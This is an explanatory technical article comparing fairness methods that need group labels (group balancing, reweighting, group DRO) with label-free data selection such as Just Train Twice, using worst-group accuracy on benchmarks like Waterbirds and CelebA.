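# Oracle group labels versus label-free data selection: how much fairness gains depend on knowing group membership

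## Groups, worst-group accuracy and who has the labels

A classifier is a machine learning model that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into species, loan applications into good and bad risks, or online comments into toxic and harmless. Developers normally train it on examples whose class they already know, adjusting it to make its average error as low as they can. The resulting model can be accurate on average but still do badly on a minority of the people or things it classifies. One common remedy is to change the training data, most simply by balancing it so that every group appears equally often. On some well-known benchmarks, this raises accuracy on the group where the model does worst by tens of percentage points. But balancing requires knowing which group each example belongs to. Often nobody knows, because annotation costs too much, privacy law prevents it, or no one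 has noticed the group on which the model does badly.

### The basic terms

A group is a subpopulation on which a model's performance is measured separately. It may be defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age for which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. Much of the technical literature instead defines groups by combining an attribute with the class, as *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022) does. A group label records which group an example belongs to, while the class label is what the model must predict. For a photograph of a gull in a bamboo forest, the class label might be "waterbird" and the group label "waterbird on land".

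Standard training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the model with the lowest average loss over all *n* training examples and ignores groups altogether:

average loss = (1/*n*) × (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example *n*)

Average accuracy weights each group by its size, so a group that makes up one per cent of the data carries one per cent of the weight. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group, regardless of its size.

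The two measures differ most when the data contain a spurious correlation, a link between an attribute and the class that holds in the training data but not in general. A minority example is a training example that does not fit the correlation.

Developers can change the training data by selection or by reweighting. Selection keeps some examples and discards the rest, for instance by cutting every group down to the size of the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the examples and makes some count for more, either by multiplying their loss or by showing them to the model more often. Drawing examples so that each group appears equally often is a form of reweighting. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, treat hard selection as the extreme case of reweighting, in which the discarded examples have a weight of zero.

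An oracle subset is a training subset chosen using the true group labels, usually with equal numbers from each group. It is called an oracle because a developer may not have those labels in practice. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) reports that, on the bird benchmark described below, training on a random subset gave a worst-group accuracy of 44.7%, while training on a random subset with balanced groups gave 89.0%. Average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.2%. Label-free selection aims for the same gain in worst-group accuracy without group labels, though it may still use class labels.

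### Waterbirds, and how a good average hides a bad group

The benchmark is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds appear in a forest, so the background predicts the type of bird very well even though it doesn't determine it.

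There are 4,795 training images. The table shows the size of each group alongside results for two models. The first is a hypothetical rule that uses only the background and predicts "waterbird" whenever there is water in it. The second is a real neural network that Kumar (2026) trained in the standard way in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Accuracy, background rule | Test accuracy, standard training (Kumar) |
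|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% | 57.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% | 93.6% |

The background rule classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%) correctly, but its worst-group accuracy is zero. Standard training does little to move a model far from such a rule, because misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land would lower average accuracy by only 1.2 points.

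Real networks learn something about birds, but they also rely on the background. Kumar's model recognises 93.6% of waterbirds over water but only 57.3% over land, a drop of 36 points. Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in 2019, with 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Their model classified essentially every training image correctly, including those in the small groups. It fitted the rare images without learning anything from them that carried over to new ones, so a developer who checked its accuracy on the training data would have seen no problem in any group.

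Average accuracy also depends on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set, because otherwise the small groups would have had too few images to measure their accuracy. Kumar's model scores 85.8% on that test set. Weighting its four group accuracies by the groups' shares of the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues do when they report averages, raises the score to 97.0%. The higher figure applies when birds nearly always appear against the expected background.

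(Anyone checking these counts against Idrissi and colleagues should know that their table exchanges both the bird names and the background names, so that the 56 waterbirds on land appear there as landbirds on water.)

Three other datasets recur alongside Waterbirds. CelebA contains celebrity photographs to classify as blond or not blond, and only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. CivilComments contains online comments to classify as toxic or not. Its 16 overlapping groups each pair one of those classes with a mention of one of eight identities, such as Muslim, Black or female. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" occur so often in the contradictions that a model can use them to predict that label.

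Researchers still rely on this small collection of datasets. For example, *ProME* (2026), which presents a new training method, uses Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. Only CelebA and CivilComments define groups by anything resembling a protected attribute. Waterbirds and MultiNLI are proxies, so results on them are relevant to fairness only to the extent that the same mechanism causes models to fail people.

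### How worst-group accuracy relates to other measures of fairness

Researchers had defined fairness in other ways before worst-group accuracy became the usual score on these benchmarks. Demographic parity requires that a decision be independent of the protected attribute, so that a bank, say, approves the same proportion of men and women. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeated two objections to it. A lender can satisfy parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, provided the percentages match. And if repayment rates really differ between groups, parity rules out even a perfect predictor. They proposed equalised odds in its place: among people with the same true outcome, the prediction must not depend on the attribute. Writing Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the truth and A for the attribute,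 the condition in the two-class case is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = *y*) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = *y*), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

When groups combine class and attribute, equalised odds and worst-group accuracy are both calculated from the accuracy on each group. On Waterbirds, equalised odds requires accuracy on waterbirds to be the same over land and over water, and likewise for landbirds. For Kumar's model, accuracy differs between the two backgrounds by 36 points for waterbirds and 22 for landbirds. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four group accuracies.

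Li and colleagues point out that the accuracy gap between any two groups is at most 100% minus the worst-group accuracy, because no group can exceed 100%. If the worst group reaches 90%, no two groups can differ by more than ten points. However, a small gap does not guarantee high worst-group accuracy. A model that is right 57% of the time on every group satisfies equalised odds exactly but performs badly for everyone.

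That asymmetry is the main argument for worst-group accuracy as a target. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) showed that when a model minimises the largest group error, and so maximises worst-group accuracy, no group has a higher error than it would under a solution that equalises errors. Where the two solutions differ, the equal-error solution adds errors to groups that the model could have served better. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down". Levelling down alone cannot raise worst-group accuracy. In the paper's example of cancer screening, equalising the detection rate can mean missing more cancers in the group with the better rate, without finding any more in the other.

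However, worst-group accuracy does not measure demographic parity, which a perfect classifier can violate, and it reveals little about false alarms. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models and found on representative datasets that worst-group accuracy rose as worst-case precision fell. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given class that are correct, so a medical model could score higher on worst-group accuracy while raising more false alarms.

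Worst-group accuracy also doesn't show whether a model's statements of confidence hold for each group. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) studies models that return a set of possible labels, with a threshold tuned so that the set contains the right one 90% of the time. In one setting, an ordinary model's sets contained the right label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Training methods designed for the worst group did not reliably fix this. Setting a separate threshold for each group closed most of the gap under every training method tested, but doing so normally requires group labels, so a model can still need them after training.

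Worst-group accuracy also depends on choices that have little to do with how well a model distinguishes the classes. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), a technique that adjusts decision thresholds lost 13.3 points of worst-group accuracy across intersectional groups, which combine attributes such as race and sex. It lost only 3.2 points on balanced accuracy, which averages a group's accuracy on actual positives and its accuracy on actual negatives. Most of the apparent loss therefore came from where the technique set the thresholds. Every worst-group figure also depends on which groups the evaluators chose to measure.

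### Three levels of access to group labels

Besides its training set, a project has a validation set, which developers hold back to choose settings, decide when to stop training and pick the final model. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, distinguish methods by which of these sets carry group labels, and Yang and colleagues use the same three settings:

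- Full labels: developers know the group of every training and validation example, and can balance the training data directly.
- Validation labels only: developers know the groups in a smaller held-out set, but not in the training data.
- No labels: developers know the groups in neither set.

Yang and colleagues call the setting with no group labels the hardest but most realistic. It is also the least studied, and Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, count only a few methods that work without group labels in either set. Jain and colleagues note that the problem has no general solution, although groups that matter in practice tend to have enough structure to allow progress.

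A method described in its paper as needing no group labels in training may still belong to the middle level. Just Train Twice (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a model, finds the examples it gets wrong and trains again with extra weight on them. None of these steps uses group labels, but the researchers chose the method's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data with known groups.

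At the middle level, a developer may use validation labels only to compare finished models, or may fit part of the model to them. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) marks whether each method used group labels for training, for tuning and early stopping, or for neither. *ProME* separately lists methods that fit to validation groups.

The test set needs group labels at all three levels. "Label-free" refers only to how a model is built, and without group labels in the test set nobody could compute worst-group accuracy or tell whether such a method had worked. The Waterbirds labels required no extra annotation, since the researchers pasted in the backgrounds themselves. For MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues moved half of the data into validation and test sets so that the rare groups would be large enough to measure.

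### The share of the oracle gain recovered

To compare a label-free method with one that knows the groups, it helps to ask how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

share recovered = (label-free result − baseline) ÷ (oracle result − baseline)

All three quantities are worst-group accuracies, and the baseline is usually standard training. Suppose standard training reaches 60%, an oracle subset 85% and a label-free subset 75%. The oracle gains 25 points and the label-free method 15, so the share recovered is 15/25, or 60%. If the oracle improved on the baseline, a share above 100% means the label-free method beat the oracle, and a negative share means it did worse than the baseline.

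Liu and colleagues (2021) found that Just Train Twice closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO, an oracle method that uses group labels to minimise the loss of the worst group. Their published accuracies give shares ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments, with 75% on Waterbirds and 81% on CelebA. More recently, Kumar inferred groups without labels and balanced them by reweighting. In one run on one dataset, this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups, which closed 82% of the gap.

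Such shares are meaningful only when the baseline, the label-free result and the oracle result come from the same experiment. With standard training on Waterbirds, Kumar obtained 57.3%, Liu and colleagues 72.6%, and Idrissi and colleagues, who tuned it thoroughly, 85.5%. Just Train Twice reached 86.7% in the 2021 experiments. Measured against Idrissi and colleagues' baseline and their oracle subset, which reached 89.1%, that result would be a third of the gain instead of three quarters.

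The ratio is meaningless when the oracle doesn't improve on standard training. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA experiments, group DRO and standard training both reached 41.1%, so the formula divides by zero. On MultiNLI, their group-balanced reweighting reached 64.8%, below standard training's 66.4%. This makes the denominator negative, so a label-free method that also lowered accuracy would get a positive share. The ratio is also unreliable when the oracle's gain is small. Idrissi and colleagues' oracle subset added 3.6 points on Waterbirds, while each method's results had a standard deviation of about one point across runs.

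## The case for group labels: balancing the training data group by group

In the Waterbirds training set, 98.4% of the photographs with a land background show a landbird, and 85.2% of those with a water background show a waterbird. If a developer uses the same number of images for each of the four combinations of bird type and background, half the birds on each background are waterbirds, so the background carries no information about the class. A model can then lower its loss only by using something else, such as the bird. This reasoning applies to any kind of model, and it is the main argument for recording each example's group.

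Balancing the classes needs no group labels, but it leaves the link between class and spurious feature in place. Waterbirds has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds. If those totals are evened up without regard to background, about 95% of each kind of bird still appears in its usual setting, so predicting the bird from the background alone remains about 95% accurate. Class balancing can help a small group that belongs to the smaller class. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA's training images, and 2.9% once blond and non-blond images are equally common. Even then, blond women outnumber blond men by more than sixteen to one.

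### Subsampling, reweighting and group DRO

In group subsampling, the developer randomly cuts every group to the size of the smallest, once, before training starts. For Waterbirds, the balanced subset has 4 × 56 = 224 of the original 4,795 images, or 4.7%, and 3,442 of the 3,498 landbirds on land go unused. For CelebA, the subset has 4 × 1,387 = 5,548 of 162,770 images, or 3.4%. Because the method succeeds despite discarding more than 95% of the data, Idrissi and colleagues question whether the usual advice to collect as much data as possible holds when the goal is worst-group accuracy. Subsampling also sped up training in their experiments, where a pass through the data took a median of 5 minutes, compared with 39 for standard training.

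Group reweighting makes each group contribute equally to the loss. If *p* is a group's share of the training data, the developer multiplies the loss on each of its examples by 1/*p*:

reweighted loss = (1/*n*) × (loss on example 1 ÷ share of its group + … + loss on example *n* ÷ share of its group)

A waterbird on land then counts 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Idrissi and colleagues instead drew examples with matching probabilities, which has the same effect on average.

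Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, sets the weights by how badly the model is doing on each group instead of by the group's size. For a model θ, its objective is:

minimise over θ: the maximum over groups *g* of (1/*n*<sub>g</sub>) × (sum of the losses of θ on the *n*<sub>g</sub> examples in group *g*)

Sagawa and colleagues introduced an algorithm in 2019 that does this during ordinary training. It keeps a weight for each group, and the weights sum to one. At each step, it takes an example from one group and multiplies that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size. It then rescales all the weights to sum to one and updates the model in proportion to the group's new weight. A group with a persistently high loss gains weight until the model improves on it.

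If the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, so that it has no misleading local minima, some fixed weighting of the groups would produce the same model as group DRO. Neural network losses are not convex, so there may be no such weighting. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a case with two data points in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6 while every fixed weighting ends at 1.0. In their main comparison, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.4% with group DRO, 88.0% with group reweighting and 63.7% with standard training. On CelebA, the figures were 88.9%, 83.3% and 47.8%, in the same order.

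### Why reweighting needs early stopping

The methods give different results when a model is large enough to memorise its training data. Idrissi and colleagues illustrated this with an artificial problem adapted from one analysed in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020).

The two classes are −1 and +1. Every example has a core feature, which always points to the right class, a spurious feature, which does so for 90% of the training examples (a correlation of 0.8), and 1,200 noise features unrelated to the class. All the features vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.15 before scaling. The core feature alone would misclassify about one example in a hundred billion, so an almost perfect solution exists. But the spurious feature has four times the scale of the core feature, and the model learns larger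 features faster. The noise features have 20 times the scale of the core feature, and there are so many that each training example has a unique noise pattern, which a model can use to memorise it.

A model trained the standard way classifies the majority by the spurious feature and memorises the minority examples from their noise, so it fails on new minority examples. After group subsampling, the spurious feature no longer predicts the class, and the model relies on the core feature. Group reweighting also reaches a good solution, but worst-group accuracy then falls as training continues, so the developer has to stop at the right moment.

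The cause is easiest to see in logistic regression, the linear model used here. Suppose that some linear model can classify all the training data correctly, and that training includes no regularisation, meaning no penalty or other limit on how closely the model fits. Training then gradually approaches what statisticians call the max-margin classifier. Up to scale, it is the set of coefficients *w* that solves this problem:

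minimise ‖*w*‖² subject to *y*<sub>i</sub>(*w* · *x*<sub>i</sub>) ≥ 1 for every training example *i*

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> stands for the example's features and *y*<sub>i</sub> for its class, and the condition requires the model to classify every example correctly by a margin. The problem doesn't include the example weights, so counting a minority example 62 times changes the course of training but still leads to the same model as standard training. Subsampling changes the final model because it removes examples and their conditions from the problem.

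In 2020 Sagawa and colleagues also explained why this end point tends to use the wrong feature. Memorising an example requires larger coefficients on the noise features, which increases ‖*w*‖². A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority examples. If the core feature is the noisier of the two, a model that relies on it has to memorise some fraction of all the examples. They proved that, under conditions of this kind, ‖*w*‖² need grow only with the size of the minority if the model relies on the spurious feature, but must grow with the size of the whole training set if it relies on the core feature. A large majority therefore makes the model more likely to rely on the spurious feature, and discarding most of the majority makes this less likely.

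They found the same pattern in photographs. When they trained networks of different widths on CelebA with group reweighting, the narrowest had a worst-group error of 25.6%, and the wide ones that fitted the training data perfectly had worst-group errors above 60%. A wide network trained on a group-balanced subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, against 11.3% for the narrowest network trained on all the data.

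Group DRO has a similar weakness, because once the loss on every training example is close to zero, the largest group loss is too. In the 2019 experiments, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 76.9% with ordinary settings and 86.0% with early stopping. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy, averaged over four datasets, fell by 12 points for group reweighting, 10.3 for group DRO and 1.5 for group subsampling.

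The same researchers pointed out that early stopping works partly by turning reweighting into a kind of subsampling. Their best reweighted Waterbirds models stopped after about three passes through the training data, or about 14,400 draws. By then, each image of a waterbird on land would have been drawn 64 times on average, while more than a third of the images of landbirds on land would never have been drawn.

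### What the labels added in 2022

Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, using the then-standard ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, ran every combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data with known groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test sets.

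| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
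| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Every method that used group labels in training had a higher average than every method that did not, but the margin was small. Group subsampling, the best way of balancing groups, averaged 78.8, which was 2.6 points more than the 76.2 for class reweighting, the best way of balancing classes. Group subsampling gained 5.3 points over standard training and class reweighting gained 2.7, so a developer who knew only the classes would have recovered about half of the oracle gain. All seven methods also used group labels in the validation set, and each lost at least ten points without them, so the 2.6 points measure only the benefit of having group labels for the training set as well.

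Group DRO's lead comes from MultiNLI, where it scored 8.4 points higher than the next method. On the other three datasets, it averaged 81.3%, compared with 82.2% for group subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI. Negation words occur in only 7% of its training pairs, so a model has to learn other patterns anyway, and group subsampling discards nearly 96% of the data to remove a correlation that affects few examples. Group DRO can put extra weight on the groups that need it without removing the correlation entirely.

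Later methods have narrowed the gap with group subsampling while using group labels only in the validation set. For example, the method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) matched or beat several methods that had group labels for all the training data.

Defenders of group labels can argue that comparing only the best results understates the labels' value, because it ignores how hard each result was to reach. On CivilComments, the five best settings for class reweighting gave worst-group accuracies from 52.6% to 68.3%, compared with 71.4% to 72.0% for group reweighting. A developer who could try only a few settings would have had a much better chance of a good result with group labels.

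LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that class balancing can also fail outright. They trained models without early stopping, for about three times as long as usual on CelebA. With class reweighting, performance collapsed during training on both CelebA and CivilComments, ending no better than without balancing. They attributed this to overfitting on the few minority examples, which the models saw repeatedly. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse, but Idrissi and colleagues had used group labels to tune it.

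Class subsampling did better on CelebA in these experiments but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Cutting the landbirds to match the number of waterbirds shrinks the group of landbirds on water from 184 images to about 56. In CelebA, the rare group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class, so class subsampling keeps all 1,387 of its images. Whether the method helps or harms therefore depends on which class contains the rare group, and a developer without group labels may have no way of knowing that.

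### When the link is real, or the balance doesn't matter

Balancing assumes that the link between group and class is spurious. If a disease really is more common in one group, removing the link from the training data discards true information. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated this case. They studied an older form of reweighting from the fairness literature, in which an example from group *s* and class *c* has the weight

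weight = P(*s*) × P(*c*) ÷ P(*s* and *c*)

These weights make group and class independent but, unlike the group reweighting described above, leave the total weight of each group and each class unchanged. In one simulation, a minority made up 20% of the population and had a true prevalence of 13.5%, compared with 10% in the majority. Overall prevalence was 10.7%, so each sick member of the minority gets a weight of about 0.79 and each sick member of the majority about 1.07. Over 3,000 repetitions, a logistic regression missed 30.7% of sick minority members without reweighting and 36.8% with it, which is 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. The difference in miss rates between the groups narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more sick people in the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked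 only accuracy and the gap between groups would have thought the method had worked.

This harms a minority more than a majority because reweighting pulls every group's predicted risk towards the overall average, which is closer to the larger group's rate. However, the simulation assumed that the recorded diagnoses were correct. Ionescu and colleagues note that if doctors underdiagnose a minority, its recorded prevalence will be too low, and reweighting may correct some of the error. They also recommend checking error rates for each group, and mention group-specific decision thresholds as an alternative. Both require group labels, so the finding counts against using the labels for reweighting but supports other uses of them.

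Exact balance isn't necessarily the best target either. The method in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reweights each example to improve worst-group performance, and the groups end up with different total weights.

For some groups, the mix of training data hardly matters. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models for chest X-rays, skin lesions, online comments and coloured digits, each on 11 datasets of equal size in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100%. The chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether its fine-tuning data contained no older patients or only older patients. The skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data contained none from that source. Neither how rare a group was nor how badly the original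 model did on it reliably predicted whether more data from that group would help.

The distance between groups in the model's internal representation, comparing only examples of the same class, predicted how much balancing changed group accuracy. The researchers used total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. They proved that if this distance is at most ε and two models share a representation, changing the mix of groups can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus any change in overall accuracy. In two large radiology models, balancing by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised average group accuracy by about three points.

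This result weakens the case for collecting protected attributes in order to balance them. It does not contradict the Waterbirds results, because Alloula and colleagues describe the groupings they varied as non-spurious, whereas balancing Waterbirds works by breaking a spurious correlation. Estimating the distance also requires group labels, though a labelled sample could be enough to decide whether labelling the rest is worthwhile.

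### Adding patients from the under-served group

Hospitals that want to serve a group better often look for more data instead of discarding what they have. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested whether this helps, using intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added either 1,000 patients from a second hospital or up to 1,000 of that hospital's patients from one ethnic group. They found no statistically significant relationship between the change in a group's share of the training data and the change in accuracy for that group. Adding more patients from the group did not reliably help either, nor did choosing hospitals whose patients resembled those in the test data.

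The choice of hospital still made a large difference. For Black patients, the best choice raised accuracy by 4.2 points on average, the median choice raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. Adding data helped when it reduced what the researchers call mean discrepancy, the difference between the share of a group's patients for whom the model predicts the outcome and the share who actually have it. A model that predicts the outcome for 30% of a group when 10% have it must be wrong about at least 20% of the group.

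These experiments did not test balancing within a single dataset. Patients from another hospital differ in many ways besides ethnicity, and those differences can outweigh the benefit of a larger sample. They cannot fully explain the results, though, because accuracy for some groups fell even when the extra patients came from the same hospital. Some groups were also very small. At one hospital where accuracy fell for patients in the category "Other", only 132 of 2,456 patients were in that category. A random test set of 400 would contain about 21 of them, so a single patient would move the group's accuracy by almost five points. The study undermines the rule of thumb that more data from a group will help that group, but hospitals would still need group labels to calculate the discrepancy and pick a better source.

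### The challenge from well-tuned standard training

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) pose a broader challenge in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, which introduces NH-Fair, a benchmark built from seven image datasets. They tuned standard training and more than a dozen alternatives separately on each dataset, using over 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. They concluded that many fairness methods do not reliably beat well-tuned standard training. The most dependable improvement came from random augmentation, which distorts the training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, and needs no group labels. The table shows the worse-off group's score for four of the methods. Scores are accuracies, except on the two skin datasets, where they are the probability (in per cent) that the model ranks a malignant case above a benign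 one.

| Dataset (what the model predicts; groups) | Standard training | Resampling | Group DRO | Random augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (wavy hair; gender) | 83.76 | 83.44 | 83.50 | 83.89 |
| UTKFace (gender; race) | 91.78 | 91.60 | 91.41 | 92.19 |
| FairFace (ethnicity; gender) | 66.34 | 64.51 | 65.22 | 67.69 |
| Facet (visible face; gender) | 64.25 | 64.13 | 64.07 | 64.94 |
| HAM10000 (malignant lesion; age) | 84.67 | 84.77 | 83.98 | 84.67 |
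| Fitzpatrick17k (malignant lesion; skin type) | 88.39 | 88.99 | 90.06 | 90.15 |
| Waterbirds (type of bird; background) | 84.20 | 84.85 | 84.45 | 84.52 |

Resampling beat standard training on three datasets and group DRO on two, mostly by less than a point. Random augmentation beat standard training on six of the seven datasets and tied with it on the other.

Defenders of group labels have two replies. The first is that NH-Fair used group labels to choose its baseline. From all the standard models it had trained, it picked the one that came closest to the best accuracy observed for each group, which requires group labels in the validation set. The result therefore shows that labels may be unnecessary for training, but not that a developer with no labels at all would do as well.

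The second reply is that NH-Fair defines groups by attribute alone, so its score for "birds on land" mixes the rare waterbirds with the far more numerous landbirds and can hide a failure on the waterbirds. Equalised odds reveals such a failure because it compares groups within each class. On this measure, where 100 means no gap, standard training scored 66.5 on Waterbirds and resampling scored 90.9. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer on group-balanced data, scored 97.8. Group DRO scored 67.3, barely better than standard training.

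This second reply works for Waterbirds but much less well for datasets of people. NH-Fair includes six of those, and resampling improved the equalised odds score by more than one point on only one of them, HAM10000. It lowered the score by two points on Facet. Tan and colleagues suspect that spurious correlations, such as the one between bird and background, are easier to remove than gaps between demographic groups, and they advise against relying on Waterbirds to judge whether a method makes a model fair.

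## The case against needing them: selecting the examples a model gets wrong

A model that classifies birds by their background makes nearly all its mistakes on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. A developer who has never considered backgrounds can still list the training images the model misclassifies, because this requires only the class labels. If many of those images come from the small groups, giving them extra weight does part of what balancing the groups would do. The label-free methods below look for errors, high losses or fragile predictions, but they all assume that a model relying on a shortcut does badly where the shortcut fails.

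### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice is the simplest of these methods, and researchers still compare newer ones with it. It has four steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop after *T* passes through the training data.
2. Collect the training examples that this network misclassifies, which Liu and colleagues call the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
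4. Train a new network on it in the standard way.

The first network has to stop training early because a large network eventually memorises the minority examples, which leaves the error set empty. If it stops too early, its errors are less informative. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when *T* was between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range. The researchers needed group-labelled validation data to find the range.

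To find out why the method worked, they looked up the true groups of the examples in each error set. The last column repeats the shares of the oracle gain given earlier.

| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Share of worst group caught in error set | Worst group's share of error set | Oracle gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | 75% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | 81% |
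| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | 48% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | 95% |

Every error set contained most of the worst group, but also a much larger number of other examples. MultiNLI had the least informative error set and the smallest recovery. The 95% on CivilComments is weak evidence for the method, because Liu and colleagues note that balancing the classes alone does about as well there as group DRO.

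The Waterbirds error set contained about 257 images. The published figures imply that roughly 49 showed waterbirds on land, 68 landbirds on water, 135 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land, so more than half fit the spurious correlation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network got these wrong because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training set. These images were still useful, since worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% without them.

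If each image in that error set counts 50 times, the background alone predicts the class for about 66% of the weighted training data, down from 95%. Exact group balance would lower this to 50%. Just Train Twice therefore balances the groups partially and the classes as well. A developer can balance the classes without an error set, and in Idrissi and colleagues' later comparison, class reweighting scored two points higher on average than Just Train Twice. Some of the 2021 gain may therefore have come from class balance.

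The method also lowered average accuracy. Across the four datasets, its average accuracy was 4.2 points below the best that any compared method reached. On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 95.6% with standard training to 88.0%.

### How many of the errors belong to the minority

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derived a formula for the minority's share of a model's errors. Let ρ be the share of training examples that fit the spurious correlation (0.95 on Waterbirds). Suppose there are two classes, and the model predicts the class the shortcut suggests with probability 1 − ε in every group.

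On a majority example, the shortcut suggests the right class, so the model is wrong with probability ε. These errors make up ερ of the training set. On a minority example, the shortcut suggests the wrong class, so the model is wrong with probability 1 − ε, and these errors make up (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) of the training set. Dividing the minority errors by all the errors gives

minority share of errors = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) ÷ [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

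In a set of 1,000 images with ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the model misclassifies 19 of the 950 majority images and 49 of the 50 minority images. Minority images account for 49 of the 68 errors, or about 72%, which is about 14 times their share of the data. The table shows the results for other values of ρ and ε.

| ρ | ε | Minority errors per 1,000 images | Majority errors per 1,000 images | Minority share of errors | Times its share of the data |
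|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 49 | 19 | 72% | 14.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 40 | 190 | 17% | 3.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.02 | 294 | 14 | 95% | 3.2 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 180 | 280 | 39% | 1.3 |

When the minority is rare, the model's errors are useful only if it follows the shortcut very closely. Minority examples make up less than half of the errors once ε exceeds 1 − ρ, which is 5% on Waterbirds. At ε = 0.5, the errors contain the same mix of examples as the training data, whatever the value of ρ.

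A weaker correlation has two opposite effects. It makes the minority larger, which raises its share of the errors, but it also makes the model rely less on the shortcut, which raises ε. In the last row, 39% of the errors come from a minority that makes up 30% of the data, so picking the errors is hardly better than picking examples at random.

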